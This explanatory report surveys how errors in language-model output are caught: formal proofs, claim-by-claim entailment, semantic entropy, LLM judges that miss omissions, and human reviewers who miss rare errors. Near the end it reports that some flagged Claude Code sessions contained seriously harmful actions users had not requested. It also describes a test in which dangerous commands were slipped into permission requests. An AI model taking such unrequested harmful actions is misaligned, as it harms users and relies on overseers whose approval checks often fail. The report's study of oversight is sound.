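The guarantee covers only what the team stated. It assumes a simplified model of one type of processor, running Linux with a fixed amount of memory and doing one thing at a time. It also covers crashes and similar failures, not whether the results are correct, so a library that turned every 4 December into 4 November could still satisfy such a proof. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published six weeks later, deals with errors of this kind, where software breaks unwritten rules for how it should behave but rarely triggers the failures that automated tools detect.

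The same gap appears when a model writes the specification as well as the program. Vempaty and colleagues reproduced an earlier system that uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the system's solutions to a standard set of coding tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted solutions contained no statement of what the result should be. For those solutions, Dafny had confirmed little more than that the code was well formed and would finish running, so the 99.1% acceptance rate doesn't measure correctness.

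Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, which always ties the proof to a separate specification. On two sets of tasks, 11.48% and 14.82% of the verified programs still failed tests that the system had not seen. A specification can be too weak. In their example, a program should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only a non-negative number, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. One remedy is to check whether the specification rejects answers known to be wrong.

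Errors can also lie in the software that a proved program runs on. The blog kirancodes.me describes a file-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, another language with a proof checker. Fuzzing later found a memory error in the program's supporting software, the Lean runtime, which the proof did not cover.

Wayne (2026), who teaches formal methods, warns against expecting too much of them in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, and points out that nobody can verify a property before specifying it. The last fault in the storm letter shows how much work that can take. Even if the insurer proved that its software never pays more than the policy limit, the letter would still contain the mistaken refusal to pay for the carpet. A simple business rule could catch that mistake, but only if somebody wrote down that clause 6.3 applies only when groundwater caused the damage,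 and if the claim file recorded the cause in a form that code can read. The insurer would need a similar rule for every clause that a model might misapply, including clauses that depend on words such as "reasonable" or "sudden", which nobody has defined exactly.

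## Checks by language models

A language model can compare the storm letter with the policy and the claim file as written, without anyone first writing a rule for each clause. It can also get the comparison wrong, so an organisation needs to know how often the check misses errors and how often it flags correct work. The main methods are to check each statement against a source, to run the model again to see whether its answer changes, and to have an LLM judge apply written criteria.

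### Testing each claim against a source

A checker that gives a whole letter a single score can easily overlook one wrong statement among twenty correct ones. To avoid this, the detector described in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) first uses a language model to split the output into short claims, each stating one fact. It then tests whether the source entails each claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim.

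The first stage prompts the model to copy claims word for word, because a paraphrase could correct the error. If the flood letter gives the customer 60 days to appeal and the model rewrites this as 30, the detector will test a claim that isn't in the letter.

The storm letter's refusal to pay for the carpet depends on the claims that clause 6.3 excludes groundwater damage and that groundwater damaged the carpet. The policy supports the first claim, but the claim file contradicts the second, so the letter should fail the check. However, if the letter only implies that groundwater was the cause, a model that lists claims by copying the letter's exact words could omit the second claim.

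The detector also needs the right source. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted errors in recent scientific papers, including misrepresentations of cited papers, and tested whether twelve AI reviewing systems found them. One of the twelve, the researchers' own SKEPTHICAL, always fetches the cited paper and gives it to a model along with the claim. In astrophysics papers it caught 46.7% of the citation errors, while no other system caught more than 26.7%. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could also have fetched the cited papers, but according to its logs it never did.

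Fetching the source made no clear difference in machine-learning papers. SKEPTHICAL caught 53.3% of the citation errors there, while three systems that were not required to fetch anything caught 58–60%. The models seemed to have learned more of this literature in training, and general knowledge of the field could expose more of the planted errors. An insurer's position is closer to the astrophysics case, since no model learns a customer's claim file in training. Even when it had the cited paper, SKEPTHICAL missed about half of the citation errors in both fields.

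### Resampling and semantic entropy

If there is no source to check an answer against, an organisation can ask the model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The idea is that the answers will vary if the model is guessing but stay the same if it has learned the answer.

Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning. Suppose the insurer asks its model ten times how long the customer with the flooded kitchen has to appeal. Six answers mean 60 days, three mean 30 days and one means 14 days. A second model sorts them into groups, putting two answers in the same group if each entails the other, so that differences in wording do not count. In the version that *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, the share of answers in each group, p, then goes into this formula:

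semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

For the ten answers, this is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten answers mean 60 days, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, the most reassuring score possible, even though every answer is wrong. The formula depends only on the sizes of the groups, so the entropy would still be 0.90 if the six matching answers had been correct.

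Resampling detectors date from 2023, when SelfCheckGPT began comparing an answer with further samples to see whether they supported or contradicted it. Semantic entropy appeared the same year. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers showed in 2024 that semantic entropy could detect some but not all hallucinations.

Researchers usually grade these detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports values between 0.72 and 0.84 for semantic entropy on five sets of questions, using the small model Gemma-7B. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors with a single procedure and reports lower values. It used four openly available models with 3 to 14 billion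 parameters and drew five extra answers for each question. The table gives the range across the four models for three of the detectors. Perplexity, the only one of the three that needs no extra answers, measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words.

| Task | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 0.59–0.66 | 0.63–0.74 | 0.67–0.76 |
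| Writing from retrieved documents | 0.51–0.61 | 0.61–0.71 | 0.62–0.74 |
| Summarising | 0.52–0.56 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.54–0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.51–0.62 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.63–0.78 |
| Writing code | 0.57–0.67 | 0.55–0.63 | 0.54–0.68 |

The extra answers that semantic entropy requires often helped little. Perplexity did better than semantic entropy for every model on every task in the table except writing code. The two papers' figures for semantic entropy may differ because their models, prompts and numbers of samples were different. Li and colleagues built their benchmark because such differences make published results hard to compare.

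Resampling does better on larger models, but methods that take much less computation can match it. *SELFDOUBT* (Pandey, Raghu and Pandey, 2026) tested seven models that reason at length before answering, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Semantic entropy with ten samples had an average AUROC of 0.74 and took about ten times the computation of a single answer. Asking the model once how confident it was gave 0.75. The paper's method reached 0.79 by combining that stated confidence with a count of words in the model's reasoning that express doubt, such as "maybe", and words that show it checking its work. About a quarter of the answers came with no expressions of doubt, and 96% of those were right.

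Resampling fails when a model repeats the same mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong and separated the errors that varied from those that were repeated every time. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 on the errors that varied and 0.36–0.54 on the repeated ones. It can do worse than chance because repeated errors have almost no entropy, while some correct answers vary and so look more suspicious. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. If that pattern continues, resampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models improve.

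Repeated sampling can also miss errors in long answers, because once a model has written a false statement, it treats that statement as given and builds on it. If the storm letter already wrongly says that groundwater soaked the carpet, ten attempts at the next sentence may all cite the groundwater exclusion, which makes the sentence look safe. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this effect in four small models. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first one in a run, and the follow-on claims were nearly four times as common.

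Answers can also disagree without any of them being wrong. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) describes a test with 539 questions, each in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one too vague to answer without clarification. On a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect, semantic entropy scored an average of 0.59 across five models at ranking answers to the questions with a single right answer. It scored 0.43 when several answers were acceptable, because a model may correctly name a different faction each time. On vague questions, the models often settled on one interpretation with little uncertainty instead of asking what the user meant. An insurer would therefore get more from resampling a specific question, such as the length of the appeal period, than from comparing whole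 letters that could differ without being wrong.

### Judges with written criteria

An LLM judge checks outputs against a written description of what counts as an error. It returns a verdict, such as pass or fail, or a score that the organisation compares with a threshold. Because the criteria are in plain language, the judge can look for faults that would be hard to express in code. Maiorano's judge, for example, rejected generic replies to specific questions.

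The wording of the criteria determines what the judge should flag. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a judge to compare an answer with a reference. The judge should flag a claim that contradicts the reference, contradicts another part of the answer or gets a checkable detail wrong, such as a name or a date. It should not flag a correct detail just because the reference doesn't mention it, or an answer that is wrong but vague.

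Those criteria suit a quiz, where the reference contains only the expected answer, but they would be too lenient for the insurer. A letter promising to pay for a hotel wouldn't contradict a policy that never mentions hotels, but it could still cost the insurer money. The insurer's judge therefore has to flag anything that the policy or the claim file doesn't support, so it will sometimes flag harmless remarks.

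### Why judges miss omissions

These criteria all concern what an output contains. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can also find what an output leaves out. The study used clinical notes like those AI scribes draft from doctor-patient conversations. In three earlier audits of such notes, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors.

The researchers needed notes with a known omission. They could not simply compare a scribe's note with a clinician's, because all 98 clinicians' notes they checked from two public collections differed materially from the transcripts of their consultations, with an average of 10.7 discrepancies per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. So they used models to list the facts in each transcript, had other models audit the lists, and repaired the notes to match. They then made 500 pairs, each with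 a repaired note and a copy containing one error. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had an added or altered statement in 202. The main results leave out five of the omission pairs because the researchers had already used those consultations in development.

Each judge read the transcript and one note. The researchers tried eight designs, covering every combination of three choices. In every design they asked the judge whether the transcript supported everything in the note, and in half of the designs they also asked whether the note left out anything important. The judge replied either with yes or no or with a score from 0 to 10. The researchers either asked once, or asked eight times and combined the replies.

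The main measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the clean one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79–0.94 on added or altered statements and 0.50–0.63 on omissions. A judge that looked only for unsupported statements and gave a single yes-or-no answer scored 0.50 on omissions.

In practice, a judge is given one note at a time, with no clean copy for comparison. On single notes, the best score-based design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance. The designs that used a yes-or-no question about missing facts flagged 40–42% of notes with an omission, but also about 32% of clean notes.

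Fox and colleagues then tried to improve the judges without changing the basic task:

- Asking about completeness as well as support raised paired discrimination on omissions by 0.05 on average, and the judges flagged more clean notes too.
- Asking for a score instead of yes or no also added about 0.05, but the judges flagged fewer notes of both kinds.
- Asking eight times instead of once made a smaller and less reliable difference.
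- An explicit instruction to report omissions raised detection in another judge from 13.1% to 25.6%. The judge still flagged 12.1% of clean notes, above the 10% that the researchers considered usable.
- A program that repeatedly rewrote the prompt and kept the versions that scored better produced gains on the notes used to select them, but these did not hold up on new notes.

A further test shows why the extra flags can mislead. The researchers took 300 clinical texts in which physicians had labelled the errors, none of which was an omission. Adding a request to check for completeness raised detection from 87.8% to 96.8%, but it also raised false alarms from 52.8% to 72.9%. When the researchers set both versions to flag 10% of the correct texts, the two versions caught the same share of the errors, so the longer prompt had made the judge flag more texts without making it any better at distinguishing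 incorrect texts from correct ones.

Letting one judge reason at length before answering raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67, but it also improved detection of added and altered statements, so the gap remained. Judges from a second model family, Gemini, had the same weakness, scoring about 0.95 on added or altered statements but 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions. One of them flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission at a false-alarm rate below 4%, so performance on single notes depends on the model.

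The likely explanation is that an omission leaves no sentence in the note for the judge to check. The judge can check an added statement by looking for support in the transcript, but to find an omission it must first identify each important fact that the note should contain, then search for it.

Earlier research outside medicine supports this explanation. Researchers gave models an original document and an edited copy, and the models found insertions far more reliably than deletions. The models got much better at finding deletions when the researchers put a marker wherever text was missing. Real checkers can't use this remedy, because placing the marker requires knowing where the omission is. The weakness may be particular to models, since physicians in another study caught omissions about as often as other errors.

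### Listing the facts first

The remedy that worked was to replace the open question with many specific ones. The judge first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether the note contains each one. A question such as "Does the note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?" gives the judge something definite to look for.

Fox and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. The first is a pipeline of separate model calls. One call lists the facts without access to the note, another removes weak entries and grades how serious it would be to omit each remaining fact, and further calls check the note for each one. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The second method does everything in a single call. Its prompt came from the prompt-rewriting program, which had added the fact-listing step without being told to. The prompt had failed earlier because the judge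 had no room to reason. Once the judge had that room, this method was the best detector in the study.

| Judge | Paired score, added or altered | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Pipeline of separate calls | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single call that lists facts first | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

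Both methods were better at finding the most important omissions. The pipeline caught 39.7% of those graded critical, and the single call caught 58.9%. The pipeline costs about $0.45 per note, ten times as much as the single call, but it identifies the missing fact, while the single call returns only a score. The pipeline scored low on added or altered statements because it is designed to find missing facts, and an invented sentence does not remove any fact from the note. Anyone using it would need a separate check for unsupported statements.

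If all 200 of the insurer's wrong letters each day had omissions and these rates applied to its letters, both checks would miss most of the wrong ones. The single call would flag about 74 of them, along with roughly 600 of the 9,800 correct letters. The pipeline would flag about 49, along with roughly 260 correct letters.

The list accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its paired discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, scored 0.79 on the same notes. An overall score hides an omission because one missing fact among about 38 hardly changes it. Averaging the pipeline's own verdicts had the same effect. On a subset of the notes, at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the average caught 7.6% of omissions, while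 flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6%.

When the note stated a fact twice and the researchers removed one mention, the pipeline caught none of the 57 omissions and the single call caught four. These omissions are often less serious, because a careful reader can still find the fact. But the remaining mention is usually under a different heading, and a doctor who looks for an allergy in the allergy section may not think to read the treatment plan.

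The pipeline may have done better partly because it starts from lists of facts, as the researchers did when they built the test. To check this, they gave ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed to a physician who did not know which verdict came from which system. The physician agreed with the pipeline on all ten. This is encouraging, but the physician was one of the paper's authors, and no independent clinician has labelled the omissions.

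The settings also failed to carry over to real notes. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 with a verified omission and 174 that an earlier audit had cleared. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with an omission and 22.4% of the cleared notes. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Real notes leave out more facts than the repaired ones did, and some of the cleared notes may have had faults that the audit missed. With a new threshold, the single call flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the cleared ones. An insurer that adopted either method would have to set its threshold on its own letters.

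### How much the reviewing system matters

In the audit by Zubeldia and colleagues, detection varied widely between models, prompts and kinds of error. The researchers planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, all more recent than the models' training data. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as a conclusion that contradicts the abstract. They ranged from subtle to blatant, and no copy of a paper contained more than four.

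Six of the twelve systems were each a single leading model given either a one-sentence request for a referee's report or 978 lines of detailed instructions. SKEPTHICAL combines models from three developers with software that checks equations and calculations. The table shows the percentage of planted errors that ten of the systems found. The columns for individual kinds of error cover only the astrophysics papers.

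| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All, astrophysics | All, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKEPTHICAL | 46.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 82.2 | 70.6 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 61.3 | 81.1 |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 26.7 | 91.1 | 71.4 | 55.6 | 61.0 | 73.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed prompt | 20.9 | 79.1 | 55.0 | 58.1 | 53.3 | 72.2 |
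| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed prompt | 11.1 | 57.8 | 45.2 | 35.6 | 37.3 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22.2 | 80.0 | 73.8 | 66.7 | 60.5 | 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9.3 | 55.8 | 32.5 | 48.8 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4.4 | 13.3 | 2.4 | 26.7 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | 8.9 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 40.7 | not tested |
| OpenReviewer-8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

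With the same one-sentence prompt, the three leading models differed by about 50 percentage points in both fields. Detailed instructions helped the weaker models most. Claude Code only read each paper and replied when given the one-sentence prompt, but the detailed prompt led it to write and run small programs to check the figures, which explains its high score on numbers. OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews of machine-learning papers, found almost nothing, even in machine-learning papers.

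Detection rates varied so much with the type of error, its severity and the model that a single average would hide most of the differences. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found four in five of the wrong numbers in astrophysics papers but fewer than one in five of the citation errors. The three strongest systems found 57–73% of the subtle errors, while the small open reviewers missed more than 95% of even the blatant ones.

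The researchers also ran the systems on unaltered papers. Excluding the small open reviewers, fewer than 9% of each system's flags were judged clearly false in astrophysics, and at most 22.7% in machine learning. These percentages are shares of a system's flags, whereas the false-alarm rate used for the insurer is the share of correct statements that a system flags. Flags about mathematics were the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

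The totals have margins of error of about five to nine points for most systems, and the margins for single kinds of error are often wider. But the largest differences between systems are far too big for sampling error to explain. The figures are also uncertain because other language models decided whether each review had found a planted error, and a person checked these decisions for only one paper.

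*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) found much lower detection with two older open models. They caught 12.1% of 145 planted errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when told to cross-check the paper's statements. Neither model detected any of the errors that reversed the direction of a trend. Giving the models the papers' figures made them find fewer errors, and half of the reviews written without the figures described them anyway.

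### Errors that human reviewers had missed

Planted errors let researchers calculate a detection rate, but they may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) looked for natural errors in 28 cancer guidelines that the medical societies of German-speaking countries had updated in 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro read each guideline and listed possible errors, and OpenAI's o4-mini-high then checked and filtered the list. The researchers verified every remaining flag themselves.

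The models found a median of 16.5 language and formatting errors per guideline, including misspelt names of diseases and chemotherapy regimens. They also found substantive errors in most of the guidelines. One guideline had a mistake in the formula for the Sokal score, which doctors use to estimate risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia. The mistake could have made a high-risk patient appear low-risk and changed their first treatment. Another guideline described a maintenance therapy as unapproved for a use that regulators had since approved. None of the errors posed an immediate danger to life, but the experts who wrote and reviewed the guidelines had missed all of them.

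Running both models cost less than $0.50 per guideline, and checking their flags took 10 to 15 minutes. That is little money and time to spend on a document that many doctors will rely on, even if the models find only some of the errors. The study can't show what share they found, because nobody reread the guidelines in full to look for the rest.

The models also had to be asked to look for errors. When Knauer and colleagues asked them to draft a guideline update instead, the models repeated an invalid trial number from a published paper without flagging it.

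## Human review of outputs

Most of the checks described so far end with a person deciding what to do about a flag. The insurer's figures are based on an assumed stop rate of 90%, with its claims handler correcting 72 of the 80 wrong letters the automated check flags each day. In experiments, reviewers have caught from below 15% to above 80% of errors.

### Noticing, verifying and correcting

To correct the error in the flood letter, a handler must notice that the appeal period needs checking, find the right clause in the policy to verify it, and change 60 days to 30 without damaging the rest of the letter. The handler can catch the storm letter's wrong total with only some arithmetic. To catch its refusal to pay for the carpet, the handler has to read both clause 6.3 and the claim file's account of where the water came from.

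Errors in a language model's output are harder to notice because the output is well written. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 studies of AI tools for clinical records and describes a shift in the clinician's role from author to editor. It warns that a fluent note with a serious error may get less scrutiny than a rough draft. An editor also has to remember or look up what the note was supposed to contain, which an author already knows.

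Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it needs. It can get worse as the machine improves, because each correct output gives the reviewer another reason to trust the next one.

Time pressure has the same effect. If one handler reads the insurer's 276 flagged letters in a seven-hour day, each letter gets about 90 seconds, which is enough to read it but hardly enough to compare it with a policy and a claim file. In one simulation that O'Kane and colleagues cite, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, the flagged letters would take three handlers a full day.

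Careful review can take longer than writing the text from scratch. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a study based on 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors. AI drafts were often too long, contained irrelevant or inaccurate details, or failed to ask a question that a doctor would have asked. When a 32-year-old woman taking a reflux drug complained of constant nausea, the draft suggested that the drug might require a change in diet. The physician instead asked whether she could be pregnant. The researchers estimated how much editing the drafts needed but have not yet measured how long doctors spend on it. If an organisation adopts AI drafting to save time, its reviewers will be under pressure to skip the slowest step, usually verification.

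### Why people miss rare errors

Even a reviewer with plenty of time tends to miss things that rarely occur. Psychologists have studied this mainly through visual search, in which people look for a target such as a gun in an X-ray of a bag. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an earlier baggage-screening experiment in which the miss rate quadrupled when the researchers cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%.

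Specialists at work show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 cases with breast cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the later session.

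People also seem more likely to miss the kinds of target that appear less often. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A claims handler who often sees wrong amounts might catch most of them and still overlook a rare wrong appeal period.

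Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. They distinguished sensitivity, which is people's ability to tell a target from a non-target, from the criterion, which is how much evidence people require before they report a target. Rarity had no consistent effect on sensitivity, but it made people require much more evidence. Professional searchers did not differ significantly from novices in this respect. The average shift in the criterion was about 1.8 standard deviations, though smaller studies found bigger shifts, which may mean journals favoured striking results.

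If the criterion is the main cause, reviewers could catch more errors by becoming more suspicious, but they would also raise more false alarms. Attention may matter too. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays, and they attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If wandering attention is the main cause, shorter sessions might help more than reminders to be suspicious.

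Reviewing a letter differs from searching a picture because the handler must understand the text and often look something up. The effect may therefore differ in size, but its direction is probably the same. A handler who read all 10,000 of the insurer's letters would find an error in one out of 50. Of the 276 flagged letters, 80 are wrong, or 29%. The automated check therefore gives the handler fewer letters to read, and a much larger share of them contain errors.

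### How many AI errors reviewers catch

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors catch mistakes in AI-drafted messages. They asked 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington to review 18 drafted replies to patients, edit them as needed and "send" them. Four drafts contained planted errors:

- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
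- a failure to recognise signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency, as a stomach bug.

*Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, from PcMED Project, reports that 13 to 15 of 20 physicians failed to fix the error in each of four faulty AI drafts. On average, the physicians missed the errors in about two-thirds of these drafts, and only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35–45% of the physicians (seven to nine) sent the faulty drafts unedited. At least four physicians must therefore have edited each faulty draft without fixing the error, so an organisation can't treat an edit as proof that somebody checked the facts.

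Only five physicians caught the missed emergency. That draft's main fault was an omission, but at most seven caught any other error, so the difference is small.

Of the 20 physicians, 18 said they trusted the AI's performance and 15 believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. Automation bias is a reasonable explanation, but every participant worked from AI drafts, so the study can't show whether they would have missed the same errors in a colleague's writing. The patients were also fictitious, and a doctor who knew the child might have read the message differently. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts contained a planted error, and errors are rarer in most real work, which should make them harder to catch.

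A much larger experiment tested human review of actions instead of text. Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

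The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). An automated check, which uses a model to assess each action, blocked 937 (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped only six that the automated check had allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Testers also did worse as a session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop. But if testers who clicked through quickly were also more likely to reach 50 requests, part of the drop comes from a change in which testers remained.

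The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command and may not have known which files mattered. A programmer protecting months of work would probably do better. Anthropic makes the automated check and gives no false-alarm rate for this comparison. A check that blocked nearly everything would also have scored well, though users would soon have noticed.

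Anthropic found a similar pattern in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the sessions, and users who chose the automated check may have been doing different work.

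Human review worked better in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025), which tested a small model that drafts discharge notes at a hospital in Seoul. Six emergency physicians wrote notes for 50 past cases by hand, took an hour's break, then edited the model's drafts for the same cases. The drafts contained one invented item, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced.

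One error and six reviewers are too few to establish a detection rate. The physicians also knew what the note should contain before they read the draft, because each had just written up the same patient without help. Someone editing a note often lacks that advantage.

Editing a draft took a median of 32 seconds, compared with 69.5 for writing a note by hand. Three other physicians then rated the notes without knowing how each one had been written. They rated the edited notes above the handwritten ones, but rated the unedited drafts slightly higher still for completeness and correctness. On a scale of 1 to 5, correctness averaged 4.45 for the drafts and 4.38 after editing. The physicians who edited the drafts had made them more concise and may have cut something useful. The difference disappeared when Song and colleagues counted only the first set of ratings for each case, so the evidence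 that editing did harm is weak. Still, the stop rate can overstate the benefit of review if reviewers spoil some correct text.

These studies suggest that the insurer should not take its 90% stop rate for granted. If its handler corrected only a third of the flagged errors, roughly as the physicians in Biro and colleagues' study did, the escape rate would be 0.02 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.33), or about 1.74%, instead of 1.28%. If the handler corrected 13.6%, as the testers did, it would be about 1.89%, only slightly below the 2% error rate without any checks. The handler's actual correction rate may well be higher than both groups' rates, because the handler sees a flag that something could be wrong, and neither group of reviewers had such a warning.

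### When review works

Human review can remove most of the errors in a text. O'Kane and colleagues cite *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), in which the share of notes with at least one clinically significant error fell from 63.6% to 7.8%. Physicians at two American health organisations had dictated the 217 notes in 2016, using speech-recognition software. Zhou and colleagues carefully transcribed each recording themselves and compared their transcript with the note at three stages. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change the note's interpretation and so affect the patient's care, directly or indirectly.

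| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Software's transcript | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| After a professional transcriptionist's edit | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| After the physician's review and signature | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

Most of the improvement came from the transcriptionists, who reduced significant errors by 91%. The physicians' review roughly halved what was left. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, Zhou and colleagues also found signs that some clinicians did not review their notes thoroughly, if at all.

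The transcriptionists had nearly every advantage that the reviewers in the previous studies lacked. Checking text was their job, and they had the recording to compare it with. Errors were also common, averaging about 38 per transcript, including trivial ones. The physicians received much cleaner text, with about two errors per note, and half of them took almost a day or longer to sign it. These errors came from 2016 transcription software. A modern language model writes more smoothly and can state something that nobody said, so a transcriptionist might not do as well with its drafts.

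How an application presents a decision may also matter. Anthropic found that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and most single actions are probably safe, so the gap does not measure how carefully people read. But a plan is easier to judge because it describes what the agent intends to do before any work has started, and the user considers it only once. A single command often makes sense only as part of a longer sequence, and a user may face hundreds of these requests in a day.

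People who find constant approval requests tiresome can also turn them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched to a mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can change or delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. If an organisation adds approval steps, its staff may therefore end up reviewing fewer decisions.

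For the insurer, this evidence favours asking handlers for fewer, larger judgements. A handler could approve the decision on a claim, with the policy and the adjuster's report open, before the model writes the letter. Code could then check that the letter matches the approved amount, deadline and clauses. The handler would still have to make the right decision, but would no longer have to search a well-written letter for a wrong number.

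### Planted errors and other aids

Many countries already require airports to plant test targets. A system called Threat Image Projection adds a picture of a gun or an explosive to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test. Airports use it mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether planted targets also help people find real ones.

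In the first experiment, students looked for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Students found more of these real targets when the researchers added 50 displays with a planted T to 250 ordinary ones and gave feedback on the planted ones. A later experiment had two rare targets, T and O, and one of them appeared in 80% of the planted displays. Overall detection of real targets rose from 68.7% to 74.4%, with very few false alarms. But most of the gain was for the target planted more often, where detection rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The increase for the other target, from 66.9% to 69.9%, could have been due to chance.

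Eye tracking in another of the experiments suggested why. Planted targets drew people's eyes towards items that resembled them, without making the search as a whole more thorough. An insurer that planted only wrong amounts might therefore make its handlers better at finding wrong amounts but not other errors. It would need to plant every type of error it worries about, including omissions and misapplied clauses.

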